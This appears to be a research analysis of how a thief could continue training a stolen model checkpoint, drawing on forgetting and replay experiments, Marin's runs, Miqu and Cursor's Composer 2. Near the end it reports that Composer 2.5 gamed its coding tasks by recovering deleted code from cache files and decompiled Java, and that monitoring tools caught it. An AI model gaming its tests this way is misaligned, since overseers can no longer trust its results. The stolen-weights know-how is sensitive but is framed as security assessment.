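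The cosine schedule makes this only a little harder. Halfway through such a run, the learning rate is still about half its peak, and the thief can lower it from there at any speed. The difference is larger near the end, when a cosine run has lowered its rate so far that the checkpoint is nearly a finished model, while a constant-rate run has yet to get its final drop in loss. A copy taken at 85% of a constant-rate run would therefore test worse than one taken at 85% of a cosine run, but would gain more from a short final phase of training. A developer who judged its checkpoints by testing them as they stood would underestimate how sensitive the constant-rate ones are.

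### Forgetting when the data change

The thief's data will differ from the developer's, and a model trained on new data gets worse at predicting the old data. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this effect with one mild and one severe change of data. For the mild change, they trained a model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and then on 300 billion of SlimPajama, which draws on many of the same kinds of source, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. For the severe change, they followed the Pile with 200 billion tokens of German web text.

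The main remedy they tested is replay, which mixes some of the old data into each batch. They kept the total number of tokens the same, so each replayed token replaced a new one. For comparison, they also trained models from scratch on both collections together, which takes much more compute than continuing an existing model. The table gives the final loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

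| Model and training | Old data (Pile) | New data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, Pile then SlimPajama | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| The same with 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| 405M, both together from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 10B, Pile then SlimPajama | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| The same with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 10B, both together from scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| 405M, Pile then German | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
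| The same with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 405M, both together from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Before training on new data, the small model had a loss of 2.17 on the Pile. Training on SlimPajama raised the loss by 0.27, so the model assigned the correct next token about 24% less probability on average (geometric mean). Training on German raised the loss by 1.39, cutting that probability to about a quarter of its original value.

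Replay removed most of this damage, and the model still learned the new data almost as well. With 5% replay, continuing the existing 10B model came within 0.02 of training from scratch on all the data and used only half the compute. This is the most important result in the table for someone who steals a checkpoint, because nearly all the compute the developer had used would still count towards the final model.

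A continued run needs very little old data when the change is mild. Half a percent replay, or 1.5 billion tokens, reduced the small model's loss on the Pile from 2.44 to 2.27. Those tokens come to around 6 GB of text, at about four characters per token. So even a tiny sample of the training data, kept next to the weights, would be useful to a thief.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that a thief without any of the developer's data could replay text generated by the model itself, but they left that for future work. The thief may not need replay. On a set of standard tests, the 10B model scored 47.5 on average after continuing without replay and 47.7 with it, compared with 43.5 before it saw SlimPajama. A higher loss on the Pile partly reflects that the model has adapted to a different mix of text, and it can still have the abilities it learned from the old one. The exception was MMLU, a broad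 test of school and university subjects, where the 10B model trained from scratch on both collections scored 37.8 and the continued models scored 28.8 and 29.9. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute that gap to the small amount of training data, and report that another group used their method on a different model and its MMLU score improved.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the model learned SlimPajama less well when they fed it one type of source at a time, from the largest to the smallest, than when they mixed the sources. They tried combining the weights of separately trained models, but their best merger of a 10B Pile model with a 10B SlimPajama model scored 41.9 on the standard tests, below either model alone.

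The advantage of a stolen checkpoint shrinks as the thief uses more of his own compute. A 10B model trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama scored 45.4, about two points below the model that started from the Pile checkpoint and then trained on the same tokens. In this comparison, the thief would use as much compute as the developer. A thief with only a tenth of that compute would gain far more from the checkpoint, because the model he could train from scratch would be much weaker. Marin, an open project that changed its data and recipe midway through a run, is a test of the same question at a more realistic scale.

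### Larger models and later stages

These experiments used very small models by current standards. Llama 3.1 405B has a thousand times as many parameters as the model that Ibrahim and colleagues continued with and without its optimizer state. They expect larger models to forget less, and their 10B model forgot slightly less than the small one (0.23 compared with 0.27). But two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and they ran each experiment only once. They tested the constant-rate schedules only on the small model and without a change of data, and they warn that a long constant phase might be unstable in larger models. A spike that a small model recovers from in a few hundred steps could also ruin a run that is already close to unstable. A thief with little compute doesn't have enough for many failed restarts.

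The optimizer may also differ from those tested. The language-model tests of missing state all used Adam or a close variant. Mitra also discarded the running averages of an image classifier trained with momentum, a simpler rule with no squared-gradient average, and the classifier's accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 1 percentage point. Topollai and Choromanska list several newer optimizers, such as Shampoo and SOAP, that keep other kinds of running statistics. The same argument about fading should apply to any running average, but none of these studies measured how long a large model takes to rebuild these statistics.

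Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of weights, called experts. An expert that handles few tokens gets noisy gradients, so the optimizer's running averages for it may stay inaccurate for longer after a restart. DeepSeek successfully continued training DeepSeek-V2, a mixture of experts, which suggests that the design alone doesn't prevent continuation. However, DeepSeek used its own pretraining data for 30% of the new training. A thief would not have that data and probably would not have the optimizer state.

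There is even less evidence on optimizer state for RL. Topollai and Choromanska cite earlier work in which clearing the state helped, because the data change as the model's behaviour changes and the old averages go out of date. If that also holds for language models, a thief who copied a checkpoint in the middle of RL would lose little by starting without the saved averages. His difficulty would be getting the tasks and scoring programs, which the developer keeps outside the checkpoint and which determine what the model learns next.

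## Marin, whose data and recipe changed midway

The experiments on restarting a run mostly used small models and changed one thing at a time. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2024, changed many things at once during runs of trillions of tokens and published the results, including its mistakes. Its staff start with the best recipe they have and alter it as data, chips and ideas arrive. They call this the Tootsie Roll process, after a sweet whose makers mix some of the previous day's batch into each new one. Anyone who continued a stolen checkpoint would have to work in much the same way, with different data, settings and machines from the developer's.

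### The 8B run

Marin's first model has 8 billion parameters and the same design as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which the project set out to match. Marin's retrospective on the run divides the 12.75 trillion tokens of training into five unplanned phases, each named after an animal.

| Phase | Tokens so far | Main data | Learning rate | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7T | 93% DCLM (filtered web text), some code and mathematics | 0.001, with short dips | 4.2M |
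| Ocelot | to 3.78T | The same | 0.0017 | 12.6M |
| Jellyfish | to 4.78T | 68% better-filtered DCLM, the rest mostly papers, mathematics and Q&A sites | Falls to 0.00017 | 12.6M |
| Phoenix | to 11.1T | Nemotron-CC (a newer web collection) and code | Back to 0.0017 | 12.6M |
| Starling | to 12.75T | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% selected sources | Falls to 0.000017 | 16.8M |

The dips in the first phase let the team see how good the model would be with a lower learning rate. When they doubled the length of each dip, the loss fell on test text that resembled the training data but rose on several other sets, including posts from 4chan. It rose because some of the test documents ended in a space, and the training documents didn't. A thief who did not know how Marin formatted its text could easily have mistaken the higher loss for damage to the model.

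The second phase began when Google gave the project a larger cluster of its TPU chips. The team tripled the batch size, which reduces the noise in each gradient by a factor of about √3, and raised the learning rate by the same factor. They also corrected a setting for how the model encodes word positions, which they had mistakenly taken from Llama 2. The loss spiked briefly and recovered. They kept the optimizer state through this change and every later one.

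By 3.7 trillion tokens the DCLM text was running out, so Marin started what it calls a cooldown, a phase in which the learning rate falls and the data improve. To choose the data, the team had run short trial cooldowns from an existing checkpoint. Adding more papers and encyclopedia articles lowered the loss on similar text but made benchmark scores worse. Marin attributes this to such sources having fewer multiple-choice questions and similar material than the open web. Scores improved only when the team also added FLAN, a Google collection of worked tasks. The best trial mix was 70% ordinary data, 15% FLAN and 15% selected sources. Adding only FLAN to the ordinary data gave worse results than using ordinary data alone.

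After this cooldown the model scored 65.3 on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, compared with 66.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The project then got more time on the chips. It raised the learning rate tenfold over 2,000 steps while training on a blend of the old and new collections, then switched fully to the new one. The team expected a large spike in the loss. The loss jumped, but it settled slightly below its level before the cooldown.

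The finished model beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 tests, tied on two and lost on three, with an average score of 66.6 against Llama's 65.3. Some wins were tiny, such as 74.5 against 74.4 on a common-sense test, and Marin warns that questions from many of these tests appear in the public training collections (Llama's training data have the same problem). It is safer to call the two models equal. That is still a good result for a run that changed its web data, raised its batch size to three and then four times the original, and cooled down twice.

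The last 8 trillion tokens raised Marin's MMLU score by only 2.3 points, from 65.3 to 67.6. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 50.9 after the first cooldown to 61.3 in the final model. But in a side experiment, Marin briefly trained the cooled model from 4.78 trillion tokens at a low learning rate with synthetic mathematics data added, and the result scored 61.1. So a copy from 37% of the way through the run, with the right data, nearly matched the final model on that test. Ai2 saw something similar with its early Olmo 3 checkpoint. The GSM8K figures need some caution, because Marin later found test questions in a cached copy of the mathematics collection it drew on.

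### A fault that appeared only at low learning rates

The Marin team had trouble fine-tuning the model on worked answers after the first cooldown. They suspected that the learning rate had not fallen far enough, since its final value was closer to OLMo 2's peak rate than to OLMo 2's final rate, so they lowered it by another factor of ten. Fine-tuning improved, but the training loss slowly began to rise, which should not happen when the updates are shrinking.

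Resetting the optimizer state didn't help, and neither did removing weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The team then reran the experiment while recording the size of each part of the model, and saw that the output layer, which scores every possible next token, kept growing. Adding z-loss, a small penalty on large scores, fixed this, and the team used it from the start of the second cooldown.

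This was an obstacle for anyone finishing the model, including a thief, but a thief could also have solved it. The diagnosis needed only the weights, some data and several test runs. Marin's developers had no private information about the cause and tried two wrong fixes before finding the right one.

### The 32B run and its loss spikes

The project used the same recipe for a model with 32 billion parameters in 2025. For about 70,000 steps training went roughly as expected, except that the loss kept jumping and falling back. According to Marin's retrospective, the team tried limiting the size of the gradients more tightly, then limiting the size of the updates, and then skipping any step whose update was unusually large. These measures made the jumps smaller but did not remove them. The team also accidentally switched off the update limit for a few thousand steps, which may have made matters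 worse.

Near step 80,000 the loss jumped and did not return to its old level. The difference was tiny, but everyone the team had consulted regarded a lasting shift as a bad sign. Skipping the step that had caused it did not work. The team then rebuilt part of the saved training state from the last good checkpoint, a method they called "necromancy", so that the update limit would be based on a correct history of past updates. The loss was steadier for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. They also replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer, while keeping the weights. The loss looked better for a while, then started climbing.

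The fix was an architecture change called QK-Norm. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. It computes two lists of numbers for every token, a "query" and a "key", and multiplies one token's query by another's key to determine how much the first token draws on the second. If the numbers in these lists grow during training, the products grow even faster, and a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the result. QK-Norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them.

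Marin loaded the weights from step 80,000 into the architecture of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, which differed from the original only in QK-Norm. It kept the optimizer state and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped once, then recovered, and the spikes never came back. The retrospective says the recovery took about 10 billion tokens, while Marin's working notes on the repair give about 6.5 billion. Marin gives no figure in hours, but at 33.6 million tokens per step, the recovery took about 200 to 300 steps, or less than 0.2% of the run.

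That speed somewhat overstates how quickly the model recovered. At 200 or 300 steps the learning rate was only a fifth to a third of its peak, and a lower rate reduces the loss by itself. According to the notes, the loss fell too far during this period before settling slightly below its old path. So the model fully recovered, but the exact number of tokens it took is not very meaningful.

### Two attempts at the last phase

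Marin trained the repaired model for another 80,000 steps and then began a cooldown of 32,000 steps, or about 1.07 trillion tokens. The resulting model did well on most tests but scored only 54.7 on GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest other model in the comparison. The team found that its mathematics data had included the GSM8K test questions. Training on test questions would normally raise a score, but these copies lacked the calculation tags used in the standard version of the test, and the model did badly when the tags appeared.

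A second fault appeared near step 190,000, when the training loss shifted to a new level while the loss on held-out text stayed the same, which suggested a change in the data rather than in the model. Marin had been shuffling its data by stepping through them at a fixed interval, and some intervals can put related documents in neighbouring batches.

The team went back to the checkpoint from step 160,000 and repeated the whole cooldown with a better shuffle and different math data, adding some Python code partway. Scores rose to 69.1 on GSM8K and from 29.3 to 42.7 on HumanEval, a coding test, and the average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2. The repeat used about a sixth as many tokens as the final model's whole training.

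The finished 32B model was about level with Google's Gemma 3 27B (65.1) and ahead of OLMo 2 32B (63.2), but behind Qwen 2.5 32B (68.1). It remained weak at mathematics. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) adds that one researcher kept the run going on most days, alongside other work. That researcher had built much of the system and could call on outside experts, so the example doesn't show that one thief could do the same.

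### Later runs

Marin has since joined Open Athena, a non-profit research lab, and grown from one full-time employee to ten. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes its newest run as almost boring. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 23 billion. According to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, it finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. That was ahead of the 1 December date in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). During the run the team changed the data mix twice and raised the context length from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. The recipe included QK-Norm and z-loss from the start.

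Other developers have also made changes at this scale. Arcee AI raised the batch size after 5 trillion tokens of its large mixture-of-experts run, and its paper *Trinity Large* reports a smooth loss curve with no spikes.

The calm came from extensive testing beforehand. Dial describes a calculation error in the output layer that occurred on about one step in 10,000, in about one run in ten, after the team moved to Nvidia chips. In a small test model, raising the learning rate of one component by 20% increased its largest gradient spike from about 6 times the median to about 60 times, and a 40% rise took it to about 700 times. The team fixed this by changing the optimizer for that component. Ibrahim and colleagues could double the peak rate of a small model with little harm, but Dial's test shows that the exact rate can matter a lot with a different design and optimizer, so a thief can't assume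 it is unimportant.

The later runs also show how fast a stolen model loses value. Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion parameters, was trained with a tenth of the compute used for the 32B model. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base version beats the 32B model on the tests published with the older model. A thief who took the 32B weights in 2025 could, a year later, have used a public recipe to train a better model from scratch with far less compute.

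### What the team had and a thief would lack

| Problem | What fixed it | What the team used | Position of someone with only the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New web data in the 8B run | Blended data and a gradual rise in learning rate | Old data, optimizer state | Can use public text and rebuild the state during warm-up |
| Loss rising at low rates (8B) | Z-loss | Its own test runs | Can run the same tests |
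| Lasting loss shift (32B) | QK-Norm | Loss history, optimizer state, other labs' reports | Has the reports but no loss history |
| Poor GSM8K score (32B) | New data and a repeated cooldown | Training files, checkpoint from step 160,000 | Can retrain but has to guess the cause |
| Poor shuffling (32B) | A better shuffle | Logs of training and held-out loss | Would use his own shuffle |

The optimizer state contributed least. Marin's team twice tried to fix training by changing the saved state, once by resetting it and once by rebuilding part of it, and neither attempt worked. But the team kept the state whenever it made a lasting change, so its runs don't show how a 32B model would recover without it. Ibrahim and colleagues' small-model tests are still the best evidence on that.

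A thief who has one checkpoint but not the training logs cannot tell whether its loss is normal for that point in the run or has just shifted for the worse, though he will have his own record once he resumes training. With two copies from different dates, he could compare them on the same text. Older copies are also useful for repairs. Besides restarting the 32B cooldown, Marin threw away one cooldown of the 8B model and kept only the checkpoint from about 3.75 trillion tokens, according to *Tootsie 8B Main Phase ("original-ocelot")*. *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")* reports that the replacement cooldown started from that checkpoint because of a mistake in the discarded run. The project kept a full checkpoint of the 8B model every 20,000 steps, about 70 in all.

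Know-how is harder to judge because Marin publishes it. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists its conclusions on tokenizers, z-loss and learning-rate schedules, which anyone, including a thief, can read. Frontier developers keep such results private. Still, some of the knowledge is in the stolen files. Anyone who copied the 32B model after step 80,000 would have had the repaired version, and would have needed the architecture with QK-Norm to run it.

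A thief with only the base model would have to do his own search for a good way to post-train it, or copy a later version. Feuer counts over 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. The released one descends from a chain of 14 models that the team fine-tuned, trained with RL and merged, and most of them got worse on at least some tests.

One outsider has tried something close to the thief's task. *Marin-8B plain CPT control, mid-trained @ 4e-4*, by wdlctc, reports training the public Phoenix checkpoint of the 8B model on about 10 billion more tokens with a falling learning rate, 0.6% of the roughly 1.65 trillion tokens Marin used after the Phoenix phase. The resulting model scored 64.3 on MMLU and 47.0 on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 and 61.3 for Marin's finished model. This is one person's unreviewed result, and the scoring may differ from Marin's. If the scores are comparable, this short run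 came close to Marin's finished model in general knowledge but fell much further behind in mathematics.

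## Miqu and Composer 2, built on another company's weights

Two companies have developed another company's weights much further than the outsider who continued training Marin's 8B checkpoint. In 2023 the French company Mistral retrained Meta's Llama 2, and the result leaked online in January 2024 under the name Miqu. In 2026 Cursor, the American maker of a coding tool, built a model called Composer 2 on weights published by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anyone could download either set of weights, so neither company stole anything. But both were in much the same technical position as a thief, because they had a model to build on and, as far as is publicly known, none of the data it was trained on.

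### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and someone posted the link on the message board 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and one machine-learning scientist wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was his company's. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), he said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model.

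Quantising a model means storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly less accurate. Storing 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 16 bits each and 35 GB at 4 bits each.

Mensch also said that Mistral "retrained this model from Llama 2" as soon as it had access to its whole cluster, because it wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Pretraining finished on the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first public model. Meta had released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and Mistral 7B came out on 27 September, so the retraining took about ten weeks at most. Mensch's mention of pretraining suggests that Mistral did more than fine-tune Llama 2, but he did not say what data, how many tokens or how much compute it used.

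A thief might not be as quick as Mistral. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had helped build the first Llama at Meta and knew far more about how Meta trained its models than an outsider would.

It is hard to tell how much Mistral improved on Llama 2. The Decoder reported on informal tests that enthusiasts ran within days of the leak. In them, Miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. These results suggest that a model built on another company's base model could compete with Mistral's own designs.

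A heavily quantised file is too coarse for further training, so within days a user had converted the leaked weights back to an unquantised format. The conversion doesn't restore the lost digits. If quantising rounds a weight of 0.137 to 0.15, the converted file also contains 0.15, but further training can move the weight from there. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's page, one user pointed out that the converted weights were worse than the originals, and another replied that people could train on them anyway. A third was running the quantised model on a rented server without a graphics chip, for $30 a month, and got answers to short queries in under a minute.

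Mensch opened that discussion himself to suggest that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he did not ask for the files to be removed, and they were still up when VentureBeat reported his confirmation. Users begged him for the full-precision weights. Mistral could be relaxed because, by its own account, it had distributed the model quite openly, pretraining had finished four months earlier, and the company had made good progress since. A developer that lost a copy of its current best model would probably react very differently.

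### How Cursor chose and retrained Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model. After users spotted references to Kimi, the company confirmed that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, the model-hosting company whose breach was discussed earlier.

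*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for its model. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 32 billion. Cursor compared it with two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on three tests. Kimi had the best coding knowledge, answering 83.2% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was better on the other two tests, predicting Cursor's private code and keeping track of a file through many edits. Cursor chose Kimi for its generally strong performance and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. A thief can't choose a base model this way, because he has to use whatever model he managed to copy.

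Cursor did not choose between the models by their scores as coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, reading files and running commands. The team found that RL can change a model's ability as an agent so much that early scores predict little about the final model. A stolen checkpoint that does badly as an agent today may therefore do well after a few weeks of RL, so its current scores may understate how dangerous it is.

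Training then had two parts. The first was continued pretraining on a large mix of data, mostly code. Most of this pretraining used sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase then extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, and a brief phase of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks came last. The loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily throughout.

The team tested whether continued pretraining still made a difference after RL. They gave three copies of a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, small, medium and large amounts of it, then put each copy through the same brief fine-tuning and the same RL run. The copies with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after it. Three copies of one model are limited evidence, but the result suggests that RL doesn't simply erase the difference between a better and a worse starting point. If so, a base model stolen late in pretraining should stay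 ahead of one stolen early, at least for a thief who can't pay for extra RL.

Cursor's work also helps answer whether a very large model can continue training without its optimizer state, which the small-model experiments left open. Cursor used AdamW, a close variant of Adam, for the continued pretraining of Composer 2. For its successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi checkpoint but used Muon, which keeps different running statistics. Moonshot's saved state, even if Cursor had it, could have matched only one of these optimizers. Cursor therefore almost certainly rebuilt the state from scratch in at least one run, on a trillion-parameter model, and the finished model was good enough to sell. The company has not published the loss from the first steps.

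### Reinforcement learning in a copy of the product

The second part was RL on coding tasks, in which the model made several attempts at each task. The score depended on whether the code was correct, how short it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. The model never trained on the same task twice.

A further penalty discouraged wasted effort:

penalty = ((1 + k × effort)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

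Effort combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, but going from 99 units to 102 adds only about 0.3. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy tasks without giving up on hard ones.

A checkpoint contains none of the infrastructure used to run these attempts, which is most of what a thief would lack. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and Cursor's system could run hundreds of thousands of these machines in a single cluster. The team also ran a second copy of Cursor's production software so that the model practised with the same tools it would have in the finished product. The training run used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four, and Fireworks ran the model to generate the attempts.

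Some of the know-how is in details that are easy to get wrong. Cursor wanted to run the model in a 4-bit number format from Nvidia to save time. In the original version, one scaling factor covered a whole block of data, so the rounding of one token depended on the others in the batch, and RL training diverged. Cursor fixed this by giving each token its own factor. A fast approximate form of division also made training diverge, but only after about a hundred steps. The team also had to add rewards during the run when the model picked up bad habits, such as writing its reasoning into code comments. A thief who read the published report would avoid some of these problems, but most frontier developers don't publish their mistakes in this much detail.

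RL may give a model new abilities, or it may only make the model use the ones it has more often. In the second case, a stolen base model already has all the abilities, and the thief only has to bring them out. Cursor's team offers some evidence for new abilities. They found that both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose during RL, while some earlier work had found that only the average improves. This evidence is limited, because the best score can also rise when RL only makes an existing ability more reliable. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 57%. The answer matters less to a thief, because an ability that works once in a hundred attempts is of little use to him unless he can check the results easily.

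### Scores before and after

The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. CursorBench uses real tasks from Cursor's engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in public software, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete tasks through a command line. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The table shows results in Cursor's harness, with Moonshot's self-reported score in brackets.

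| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

On CursorBench, Kimi went from below Composer 1 to above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9), two of the strongest models available at the time. It gained 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench, depending on which score for Kimi is used. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained 8.6 points in Cursor's harness but less than one point compared with Moonshot's own figure, and Cursor calls Kimi and Composer 2 similar on that benchmark.

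Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, the test most like its training. CursorBench tasks are vague and long, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests, and Cursor trained the model on similar work in the same harness. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that an old snapshot of the company's codebase was accidentally included in the training data for Grok 4.5, a later model that Cursor helped to train, and gave that model an advantage on CursorBench. There is no sign that this happened with Composer 2, but its 25-point gain is best read as an upper limit on how much it improved at coding in general.

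The table also suggests how much a better starting point can help. Cursor says it scaled up RL more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5, and the CursorBench score rose by about 6 points. For Composer 2, the company added continued pretraining, and the score rose by 17 points. Cursor changed several things at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new base from the effects of the new data and still more RL.

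### The share of compute that came from the base

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 went into its base model, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). eWeek also attributes this figure to him. The technical report doesn't give a figure, so the claim rests on Cursor's word, and Cursor had a reason to stress how much it had added because critics were accusing it of passing off a Chinese model as its own. It is also unclear what the quarter includes, because Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base model without stating whether the checkpoint had already been through Moonshot's post-training.

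If the figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the starting model. Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built from the same checkpoint. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that, by Cursor's account, 85% of the compute went to extra training and RL. That leaves 15% for the base model, so Cursor's share had grown to nearly six times Moonshot's.

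DeepSeek's figures from a year earlier look very different. The company turned its V3 base model into R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, mostly through RL. Its V3 technical report put the final training run at about 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.58 million at $2 an hour. Its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 put the cost of the further training at $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental first version. These figures cover chip time but not staff, and the V3 figure leaves out earlier research and test runs.

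| Model | Released | Starting point | Base's share of compute | Later training, as a multiple of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 base | About 95% | 0.05 |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | About 25% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | About 15% | 5.7 |

The rise is real but smaller than these three models suggest. Cursor's figures include continued pretraining, and the company doesn't publish the split, so RL's share could be well below 75%. Cursor is also unusual because a company that gets its base model for free can spend its whole budget on later training. Developers that pay for both stages spend a smaller fraction on RL. Ai2's long RL run for Olmo 3 32B cost about $226,000 at the same $2 an hour, which is 8% of what the rest of the model's training had cost. By contrast, xAI described the RL for Grok 4, its flagship model of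 July 2025, as on the scale of pretraining.

### What a stolen base model saves

The multiples in the last column show how much compute a thief would still need. Suppose a base model took 100 units of compute to pretrain. Adding reasoning the way DeepSeek did takes about 5 more, so the theft saves him 95% of the total. Building something like Composer 2 takes another 300. With 300 units, he could instead have pretrained his own base model with 100 and spent the other 200 on RL. The theft therefore gives him the equivalent of a third more compute, plus the benefit of whatever the developer knew about pretraining that he didn't. This is useful, but much less than the 95% saving. Stealing a base model therefore helps most if the thief has a small budget and wants the early gains from RL, which take little compute.

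Those early gains can be large, as they were for Olmo 3 32B in mathematics, which is the main reason not to take the compute shares too literally. If the same pattern holds at the frontier, a thief with a stolen base model could get most of the benefit in areas like mathematics for a small part of the developer's spending. Long coding tasks seem to behave differently. Cursor's scores kept rising as it added compute, and the benefit of the extra training shows up in agents that can work for hours without help.

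Anybody can also download Kimi K2.5 for free and do what Cursor did, so a stolen base model is worth only as much as its advantage over the best open-weight model, minus the trouble of stealing it. That advantage can disappear quickly, as it did with Marin's 32B model. A checkpoint from late in RL is worth more because it contains the compute from both stages and the results of all the developer's tasks and scoring. For companies that now spend heavily on RL, the most valuable files on the cluster are the checkpoints from the last weeks of post-training.

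The tasks may be getting easier to produce. For Composer 2.5, one of Cursor's methods was to have an agent delete a feature from a working program that came with tests, then ask the model to rewrite the feature and use the tests to score it. A thief could do this with public code. For Grok 4.5, engineers at Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, specified problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of agents then built the environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. A thief who stole a capable model could use it to build environments in the same way.

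A thief who continued training a stolen model would still have to catch it cheating. Composer 2.5 learned to get round some of the deletion tasks. Once it worked out a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools built for the purpose. Without such tools, a thief might reward the cheating for weeks and train the model to look for leftover files instead of solving the tasks.

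Cursor has since stopped relying on other companies' weights for its largest models. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX and said a shortage of compute had held its training back. The following month it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Grok 4.5, which the two companies released in July, is probably that model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to Cursor (2026). Once it had enough chips, Cursor chose to pay for its own pretraining, even though it had a working method for extending another company's model. It also kept selling Composer 2.5 and promised more models of that size, so the cheaper method was still worthwhile.

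Both companies started from a finished model, so they avoided the harder parts of a thief's problem, such as working out how far a run had got, whether its loss was normal or how to lower the learning rate partway through. Meta and Moonshot had published papers describing the architectures, and the weights came with code to run them. Cursor lists more than 50 contributors to Composer 2 and had a hosting company that already ran the base model. Moonshot was a willing partner, which may have spared Cursor some experiments that a thief would have to run. Cursor's legal position also let it hire openly, rent Nvidia's newest chips in several regions and sell the result. A state could probably match most of these advantages, but a criminal group could not.

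## What weights reveal about the data and methods behind them

Without papers like those Cursor and Mistral could read, a thief would have to work out the data mix and training recipe, and the stolen files are the obvious place to start. They reveal almost all of the model's design but only traces of how the developer trained it.

### What the file layout gives away

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that traces the ancestry of open-weight models. It first reads each file's header, a few kilobytes that list the name, number format and shape of every block of weights. From that list anyone can see how many layers the model has, how wide they are and whether it is a mixture of experts. The first matrix usually has one row per token, so the number of rows gives the size of the vocabulary.

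A design choice appears in the header's list only if it adds or reshapes weights. Someone comparing Marin's 32B model before and after the repair at step 80,000 would find new blocks of weights in every attention layer, with names that indicate QK-Norm. Z-loss, the penalty that fixed Marin's 8B run at low learning rates, doesn't appear in the header because it is a term in the loss and adds no weights. The number of experts each token uses is also missing, because it is a setting in the program that runs the model. A thief without that program could try several values and keep the one with the lowest loss.

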